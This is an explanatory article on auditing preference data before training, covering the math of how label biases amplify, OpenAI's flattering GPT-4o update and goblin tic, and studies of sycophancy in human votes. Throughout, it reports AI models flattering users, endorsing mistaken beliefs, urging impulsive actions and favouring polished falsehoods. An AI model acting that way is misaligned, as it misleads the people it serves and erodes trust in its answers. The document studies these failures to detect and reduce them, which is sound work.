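# Auditing preference data for harmful style biases before training

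## Preference data, and how a small bias in it grows in training

To make preference data, a developer collects two responses to a prompt from one or more language models and asks a person or another model to mark the better one. Training on many thousands of these judgments pushes a chat model toward the kind of response the judges preferred. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Developers rely on preference training for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact.

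If the preferred responses also tend to be longer, more flattering or more confident than the others, the model learns those traits as well. A style bias is a systematic tendency of the labels to favour a way of responding that does not itself make the response better. Auditing preference data means looking for such biases before using the data to optimise the final model. Looking this early matters because training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a large change in the model's behaviour.

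### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). The AI company Anthropic built an early and influential collection of these pairs, HH-RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn, they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate red-teaming task, workers tried to draw harmful answers out of the models and picked the more harmful response. The interface also recorded how strongly workers preferred one response, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data at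 the time the team vetted its workforce.

The label in such a pair is relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and that both may be wrong. Labels can come from paid workers, from users of a product who pick between two answers, and from LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score responses. Simple rules can also supply labels, for instance when only one of two answers to a mathematics problem is correct. Some recent datasets are built without judging individual pairs. In delta learning, the developer takes the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, and assumes that the strong model is better on average.

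A handful of datasets recur in the audits:

- HH-RLHF holds about 140,000 comparisons in its main part, roughly 96,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 from red-teaming, with another 22,000 from a later round.
- Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie.
- Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.
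- *UltraFeedback* (2023) has no human labels: GPT-4 scores four responses to each prompt, and developers make pairs by setting the best-scored response against a lower-scored one.
- The Tülu mixtures, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with *Tulu 3* (2024), compare responses from Ai2's own fine-tuned model with responses from other models.
- Dolci, the training data for Ai2's later model family in *Olmo 3* (2025), includes a preference set that combines delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model.

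### From pairs to a trained model

To learn from pairs, a training method needs a link between a label and a number. Nearly all of them use the model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score, the reward r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

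When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards. By the same formula, a response that wins with probability p has a lead of ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one such score for a prompt and response. Developers fit it by adjusting its weights until the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the labels in the dataset. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its responses earn high scores. Left unchecked, this would drag the model toward odd texts that happen to score well, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty: a coefficient β times the KL divergence,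 a measure of how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from where it started. With "policy" as the term for a model viewed as a distribution over responses, the objective has an exact solution:

trained policy(y | x) = base policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, training therefore reweights the base model's response probabilities. A small β constrains the model only weakly to stay close to the base model, so the reweighting is strong.

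Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the equation above for the reward, which gives r = β × ln(trained policy / base policy) + β × ln Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. This leaves a Bradley-Terry formula in which the chat model's own probabilities replace the reward, and developers can fit it directly to the pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger change when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. A bias in the pairs reaches the model by either method, but with DPO auditors have no separate reward model to examine.

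### A tilt of five points

Suppose labellers compare pairs of responses that are identical except that one opens with a compliment to the user. They pick the one with the compliment 55% of the time. Most people would call that close to indifference.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula the compliment is worth ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points of reward. With β at 0.1, a common order of magnitude for DPO, the optimum multiplies the odds of a complimentary opening by exp(0.2/0.1), which is about 7.4. If the base model opened 10% of its responses with a compliment, the odds were 1 to 9. They become 7.4 to 9, and the share rises to about 45%. The same calculation for other tilts and other values of β gives the following shares after training, always from a start of 10%:

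| Win rate of the trait in otherwise equal pairs | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 55% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 14% | 87% | 99.7% |

The arithmetic assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but real runs stop earlier. Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient to 0.001, a value at which the formula would make the compliment nearly certain, and remarked that the penalty probably had little effect during most of the run. In such a case, the length of the run limits the drift more than the penalty does, and the formula gives only the drift's direction.

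It also assumes that the trait is independent of everything else the reward measures. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same assumption to split the exponent into a sum of terms, one for each trait, so that each trait's odds change by its own factor. Real traits are correlated. The odds of a compliment rise less than 7.4-fold if compliments mostly open otherwise weak answers, because the penalty for weakness offsets part of the gain, and more than 7.4-fold if they mostly open strong ones. The 45% is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

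### When optimisation amplifies a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, do without the independence assumption. Their subject is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user where the case calls for correction or qualification, though the first part of their analysis holds for any trait. (Their β is one divided by DPO's, so a larger value means more pressure; the formulas here keep DPO's convention.) Let g equal 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it does not. For a given prompt, the optimum changes the share of responses with the trait by

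Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the responses of the base policy. The trait spreads exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, those with the trait tend to carry the larger exponential weights. For a yes-or-no trait one can write the same change as p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the trait's share before training, m₁ the average weight of responses with it and m₀ the average weight of responses without it. In the example of the compliment, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and the expression gives the same rise from 10% to 45%. The factor p(1 − p) matters too. A model that almost never endorses a certain false belief, however the user phrases the question, gives training almost nothing to amplify.

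Under weak pressure, meaning a large β, the exponential is nearly linear, so the condition for the trait to spread is simply that its responses earn a higher average reward than the others. This difference, the mean gap, is the easiest quantity for an audit to estimate, but it can be misleading under strong pressure. Suppose that agreeing responses always earn 1 point, while corrections earn 0 except for one in a hundred that earns 10. The means are 1 and 0.1, so weak pressure increases agreement. Once β falls below about 2.6, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing responses, and agreement declines. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make agreement spread even when corrections earn more on average.

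Shapira and colleagues trace the mean gap to the labels. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting response, can create it. Labeller bias is measured as the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing response, averaged over the mixed pairs. If a single score per response can reproduce the labellers' choices exactly, this average equals the mean gap, so labeller bias produces a reward for agreement if and only if the average is above zero.

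An audit that reports how often the flattering response won can get the direction of the bias wrong when some losses are very lopsided. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all mixed pairs. But the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction. Estimating the log-odds properly takes several labels on the same pair. HH-RLHF has no such repeats by design, because one worker labels each turn as the conversation goes on. Community Alignment has more than 2,500 sets of responses with at least ten annotators each.

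The equality does not hold when no single score fits the choices. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists reasons to expect this: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular. For that case, Shapira and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that the reward still favours agreement if the labellers' tilt exceeds a margin that grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. They also give an example with four responses in which the labels tilt toward agreement (an average log-odds of 0.32) but the best-fitting reward leans slightly against it.

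Their experiment suggests that the harmful case is common but occurs on a minority of prompts. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then sampled several responses from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As predicted, taking more samples made the answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. The 30 to 40% figure may not reflect agreement alone, because the two groups of responses were generated with different instructions and the experiment did not control for length or warmth of tone.

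### Why correlation is enough

This can happen even if labellers have no preference for the trait itself. The training loss depends on two texts and a label, not on the reason for the label. Suppose that careful answers have headings more often. Labellers choose these answers for their care, but headings now predict the label too, and a reward model that detects headings more reliably than care will attribute some of the value of care to headings. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as underspecification. The exponent includes a term for every trait correlated with the label, intended or not, and training increases all of these traits.

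Bai and colleagues tested reward models on two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed but gave the wrong number of electors, and the reward models strongly favoured it. People had written both answers, whereas the reward models had trained only on text from language models, so unfamiliarity with human writing may explain part of the failure. Still, in their other confident errors on that test, the reward models also favoured a polished answer over an honest admission of ignorance.

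Many style biases, such as overusing bullet points, do little harm. A bias becomes harmful when it makes a model less truthful, less safe or less fair. Sycophancy makes a model less truthful whenever the user is mistaken, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 showed that it can reach a mass product. It is also unsafe if the mistaken belief concerns a drug dose, as is a habit of ready compliance that extends to dangerous requests. A model is less fair when it gives everybody the manner that one group of labellers happened to like. An audit therefore has to do more than find that a trait predicts the labels. Someone must also decide whether the trait is a defect in a given context, because directness or warmth may improve some answers and harm others.

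### Prompts, candidates and labels

Bias can enter a preference dataset through the prompts, through the candidate responses or through the labels, and each calls for a different repair.

The prompts determine which situations the data cover. A model can learn to correct mistaken users only from prompts that contain mistakes, and if these are rare, a bias toward agreement on them will barely affect an average over the whole dataset. Balancing the topics does not remove this bias. As Shapira and colleagues observe, a labeller who favours whatever stance the prompt expresses will reward agreement on both sides of a political question, so a balanced dataset can still teach the model to agree. In a conversation, the earlier turns are also part of the prompt. HH-RLHF's helpfulness conversations continued from the better response, while its red-teaming conversations continued from the more harmful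 one. Bai and colleagues chose the more harmful response so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, but they believe that the difference between the two tasks made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

Labellers can only express preferences among the candidate responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers they preferred to everyday prompts, and put the same prompts to 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely, but the models' English answers clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When a model produced four candidates by the usual random sampling, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no answer that leaned toward traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Fixing this requires better candidates,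 because better labelling cannot supply the missing answers. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a security-minded answer from 30% to 53%.

Candidate responses can also introduce a bias if they differ too consistently. When the chosen responses come from one model and the rejected ones from another, every habit that distinguishes the two models correlates with the label, whether or not a judge would prefer it. One habit that is easy to measure is length. *Olmo 3* reports that in a fifth of Dolci's delta-learning pairs, the chosen response is at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one (a token is a word or part of one). The figure for Dolci's GPT-judged pairs is almost the same, 538, so using a judge to choose does not guarantee a closer match in length.

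Labels are the most familiar source of bias. HH-RLHF's instructions told workers that lying is not helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. If such disagreement is random, it matters less than it seems to, because random errors favour a trait as often as they count against it and average out over many pairs. A bias that labellers share does not average out; if they choose the response with a compliment 55% of the time, collecting ten times as many labels only measures that 55% more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesises that strain or distressing material could shift many annotators' judgement in the same direction, and that this shift would survive averaging and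 enter the reward. The paper proposes a way to test this but does not measure such a shift. The concern applies even more directly to an LLM judge, because a single model labels the whole dataset and any bias it has recurs in every pair.

Who labels the data may matter as much as how carefully they label it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an earlier study of human preference data, found that labellers are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. They may be being polite to the user, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Shared mistakes should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as in HH-RLHF. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data yield more sycophantic models than data from independent labellers, but they do not test this. However, Lambert mentions that separating the two roles makes multi-turn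 conversations impractical, because they have to continue in real time from the response the user chose.

### Reading traits from a model's activations

To find a bias, an auditor must measure traits in a very large number of responses. Counting words or emojis is simple, and an LLM judge can rate vaguer traits such as warmth. Several audits instead measure traits using a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. Activations contain much of the information the model has extracted from the text, but a single number in them is often hard to interpret.

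A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the activations into a more readable form. It learns a large dictionary of features and must rebuild each list of activations from only a few of those features. This constraint leads many features to respond to something a person can name, such as an apology, a table or a refusal. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or have a language model do so. An auditor can then run the chosen and rejected responses through the network and list the features that differ most between them, including ones nobody thought to look for. A large dictionary may split one behaviour across many narrow features, so Bhalla and colleagues first group features that tend to be active together.

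A trait direction measures only one trait, which the auditor has to name in advance. To compute it, the auditor collects responses that show the trait and responses that do not, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction in activation space. Projecting a new response's activations onto this direction gives a number for how strongly the response shows the trait. The average difference in that number between chosen and rejected responses is one form of the chosen-rejected gap. A direction might track something that merely accompanies the trait, so researchers often add it to the activations of a running model and observe the effect. In one such check, from a Stanford student project, the *CS 224R Final Report*, adding a sycophancy direction raised a judge's sycophancy score for the model's answers from 4 to 90 while the answers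 stayed coherent.

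## OpenAI's user feedback and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users. Part of the training reward came from users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers, so checking that feedback before training might have revealed the bias. Any judgment about whether it would have must rest partly on inference, because OpenAI's accounts include neither the ratings nor their weight in the reward.

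### The update and the rollback

OpenAI first explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company had wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the answers became disingenuously supportive. OpenAI published a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

According to the longer post, OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on what it knows about a user. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up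 and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. User memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

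Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer diagnosis in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams reviewed what went into the update and found that it gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also report that the late March version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. If the March version already flattered users, the reward signal added in April can explain only the increase in flattery. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, so earlier versions may also have learned from them in some other way.

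### Why the launch went ahead

Every check OpenAI describes examined the trained model. Offline evaluations tested it on fixed sets of prompts in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts talked to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage with those for the old version.

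The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that users were more likely to come back daily to this version, and that return rates had become an important measure at the company. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

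OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off" and were concerned about its tone and style, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The newspaper's sources remember a more specific warning. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI launched the model because of its favourable numbers, despite the testers' subjective doubts. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

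The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it counted thumbs-ups, and training had rewarded the model for answers that earn them. A model that has learned to please raters should do well on such a test whether it pleases them with better answers or with praise.

### What the ratings could have shown

An audit of the thumbs data would probably have found some bias toward agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* had already found one in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic released. Those comparisons pair two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so an auditor cannot directly compute the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

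The simplest substitute is to compare all the liked answers with all the disliked ones, but this mixes the effect of flattery with differences between conversations. People who share good news may get warm answers and press thumbs-up partly because they are already happy, while people with a broken program get dry answers and press thumbs-down when the fix fails. Users also choose when to rate, so people who felt strongly may be overrepresented. A better check would be to train a small reward model on the ratings and have it score pairs of answers to the same prompt, one agreeing with a mistaken user and one correcting them. If the agreeing answers scored higher, the auditor would have found the bias before it reached ChatGPT.

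Even this check would have revealed little about later effects on users. A person who gets enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may rate the answer highly and regret it a month later, but the rating records only the first reaction. The feedback is still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. An auditor who found a tilt toward flattery would therefore have had to decide how much of it to tolerate, which depends on the rest of the reward.

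### How separate changes can add up to flattery

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the primary reward signal takes 0.30 points from a flattering answer, and the new user-feedback signal, at the weight chosen for it, adds 0.25. Suppose also that some other change in the same update halves the influence of the primary signal. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example of the compliment, the odds of a flattering answer change as follows:

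| Training set-up | Primary signal | User feedback | Total | Odds of flattery multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Feedback added | −0.30 | +0.25 | −0.05 | 0.6 |
| Primary signal halved | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.2 |
| Both changes | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 2.7 |

Training still reduces flattery with either change alone, but nearly triples the odds of flattery with both. This fits OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually, though the company has not published figures to confirm this mechanism. An audit of the feedback would give the same value, +0.25, for the second and fourth rows. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor needs the other signals and their weights, and has to score the same answers with the combined reward.

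The table also suggests that a test for sycophancy would have helped even when staff tried the changes one at a time. Each change on its own makes the model more flattering than it was under the old set-up, because it removes some of the pressure that had kept flattery down. OpenAI did not require such a test for launch, so these increases could go unnoticed until staff combined the changes.

Memory adds a problem that no reweighting addresses, because it changes what information the model has about the user when it answers. Ratings from conversations in which the model had little information about the user may not show how it will behave once it can tailor its agreement to a particular person.

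### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a sillier habit to its training reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and while staff were investigating its verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for those words too. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out, and "gremlin" 52% more often, but the company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

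The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some excess was to be expected because its system prompt asked for playful language. To see whether training had added to it, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets that staff examined. This percentage does not show how often those outputs scored higher in individual comparisons, or by how much.

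The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more frequent with the prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it, from a lower starting point. OpenAI infers that the style transferred, and describes a loop that could reinforce it: the model produces rewarded answers that mention goblins, some of these answers become SFT data, and the next round of training makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing the two words. The evidence for transfer is good but circumstantial, since OpenAI does not report a matching training run without the Nerdy reward.

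In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to the model's prompt in Codex.

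The investigators could have run the same comparison before training, on any batch of answers that the reward had scored. The check is easy because it only involves searching for a word, grouping the answers by task, and comparing the scores. For this reason, research on Dolci uses a synthetic version of the goblin habit as a test case. Knowing which word to search for was harder, and deciding which words were tics took some judgement. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be further tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

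No single word identifies flattery. "That's a great idea" is sycophantic only if the idea is bad, so counting the phrase can't separate flattery from deserved praise. One user mockingly asked the April version of GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model answered that it "has potential". A search for insults or superlatives would miss that answer. A person or an LLM judge has to assess the business idea to recognise the problem, and a judge that favours encouraging answers may still miss it.

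### What developers have changed since

Most of the remedies OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o episode concern the finished model. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try models earlier. OpenAI came closest to addressing the data in its first post, where it said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither post mentions auditing the ratings before training.

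According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the main model, released in August 2025, scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying ones. In the invented example, this method would add another negative number to the total. It can work even if the user feedback still favours flattery, but it relies on the scorer to recognise sycophancy. If similar scorers produced both the reward and the test results, the tests would also miss any kind of sycophancy that the reward missed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced another evaluation set for emotional reliance.

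OpenAI has also begun to search real conversations for faults that nobody thought to test for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used LLM judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to assess whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The method seems less suited to detecting flattery, because a flattered user often leaves in a better mood.

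For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, had another model summarise them and rate how surprising or concerning the behaviour was, and gave the results to researchers. This review took place during training and examined the model's behaviour, mostly for cheating on tasks, so it was not an audit of preference pairs. In separate work on personal advice, Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and found that its rate of sycophancy in that area was half that of Opus 4.6. Advice in other areas also improved.

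Ai2, however, has described checking its preference data for one style bias, length, before training on it. *Olmo 3* reports that Ai2 reduced the length gap by filtering the chat and multi-turn parts of the data so that the two responses in a pair differed by at most 100 tokens. Length suits this treatment because a program can count tokens and a developer can set a limit without judging the answer. These statements from OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe a comparable check for flattery.

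## Agreement with the user in human votes

Researchers have looked for a bias toward agreeing with the user in several public preference datasets, and they usually find one. It is harder to determine how much this bias matters, because agreeing is often right. A model should confirm a correct answer and respect the user's personal tastes, so an audit that only counts agreement cannot distinguish a reasonable preference from a preference for flattery.

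### A regression on Anthropic's comparisons

The first audit of this kind appeared in October 2023, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic. They drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 24 traits. These included truthfulness, politeness, humour, structure, an authoritative tone, and agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs. For each trait, GPT-4 picked the response that showed more of it or rated the two equal, which gave a value of +1, −1 or 0.

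A logistic regression then predicted the human vote from these values:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)))

Each φ is GPT-4's label for one trait, and each α is that trait's weight in the regression. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a response's reward written as a sum over named traits. Each weight estimates how much a trait helps when the two responses are equal on all the others. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that every trait probably matters little and is as likely to hurt as to help. The weights moved away from this prior only as far as the votes required.

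The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of the votes in a held-out set of 1,000 pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reaches about 72%. No trait on its own moved a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest traits, and truthfulness also helped. Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression on six subsets of the data and with individual traits left out. Agreement ranked near the top every time, though an authoritative tone ranked above it in some runs. They got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling.

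By the same arithmetic as for the compliment, with β at 0.1, a trait that wins 56% of otherwise equal pairs, only six points above even, would rise from 10% of responses to about 55%.

The method is limited for this purpose because it gives agreement with the user a single weight, whether the user is right or wrong. GPT-4 judged truthfulness separately, so the weight describes how much agreement with the user matters when two responses are equally truthful. That weight could come entirely from conversations in which the user was right. Testing this would require an extra term for agreement with a mistaken user, but GPT-4 had not labelled which users were mistaken.

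### Persuasive answers to mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues tested mistaken users in a separate experiment. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, using Claude 2's estimate of how likely each one was to be true. An easy one is that organs work independently of each other, and a hard one is that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, they prepared a short correction, a longer correction that explained the error, and a sycophantic answer. To make the sycophantic answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

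The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a short correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer in 45% of cases. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They also tended to prefer the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

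This is good evidence that people can reward a well-written falsehood that they cannot check. It is weaker evidence of how often they do so in ordinary data, where few wrong answers are the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers also judged replies to other people's messages, so they should have been less likely to share the user's mistake than HH-RLHF's workers, who judged replies to their own.

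The same paper partly tests whether a model learned the bias in the data. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly praised arguments that the user liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often and followed users' wrong suggestions less. The reward model was also trained on data other than HH-RLHF, including AI judgments of harmlessness, so neither result isolates the effect of these votes. The results do show that optimising against one reward model can increase some forms of sycophancy and reduce others, and that the direction can depend on the optimisation method.

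### Small gaps in advice, and two that cancel

Many users who want to be flattered describe a quarrel or a plan and ask for advice, without stating a claim that could be true or false. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) therefore measured what it calls social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. GPT-4o marked whether a response validated the user's feelings, whether it made suggestions where it could have given clear guidance, and whether it accepted the user's framing of the problem. These marks matched the majority of three human annotators on 83 to 88% of a test sample, depending on the trait.

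They applied these measures to about 1,400 requests for personal advice from three datasets, PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback, and to 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In the advice data, 38% of preferred responses validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the others. In HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4%. Preferred responses were also a little less direct, by 4 points in the advice data and 6 in HH-RLHF. For PRISM and UltraFeedback, they compared the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, which should make any gap larger than it would be between random pairs. UltraFeedback's scores also come from GPT-4, so the advice figures don't reflect only human preferences.

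In HH-RLHF as a whole, 55% of both the preferred and the rejected responses accepted the user's framing. In the helpfulness half, the rates were 79% for preferred responses and 60% for rejected ones, but in the harmlessness half they were 31% and 49%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this reversal to the many refusals in the harmlessness half, which challenge the premise of a request. An auditor who saw only the combined figure would conclude that the data are neutral about framing, even though they push a model strongly toward accepting the user's framing on helpfulness prompts and strongly away from it on harmlessness prompts.

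GPT-4o was instructed to judge only whether the trait was present, so these measures don't capture whether the user deserved the response. For example, validation includes both telling a new mother that it is normal to feel awkward about making friends and sympathizing with someone who has just behaved badly.

### Judging the claim before the response

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) re-examines the human votes with a measure that takes the user's claim into account. It counts agreement as sycophancy only when the response endorses something the user said that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Agreement is appropriate when the claim is sound or the matter is the user's to decide.

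Their grader is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the main analysis, that works in two phases. It begins with what the user has claimed and gives each claim one of seven labels:

- valid;
- partially valid, meaning true but missing an important qualification;
- invalid, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space;
- unsupported, such as the claim that turmeric cures arthritis;
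- contested, where experts disagree;
- religious or value-based;
- unverifiable, such as a report that the user's boss shouted at them today.

It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The second phase rates the response's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Fixed rules then combine the results of the two phases. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

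In one of the paper's examples, a landlord ignored black mould until a tenant's daughter fell ill, and the tenant now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings using several fake accounts. A response can sympathise with the tenant's anger, but going along with the fake accounts is inappropriate agreement, even if the response never explicitly endorses the plan.

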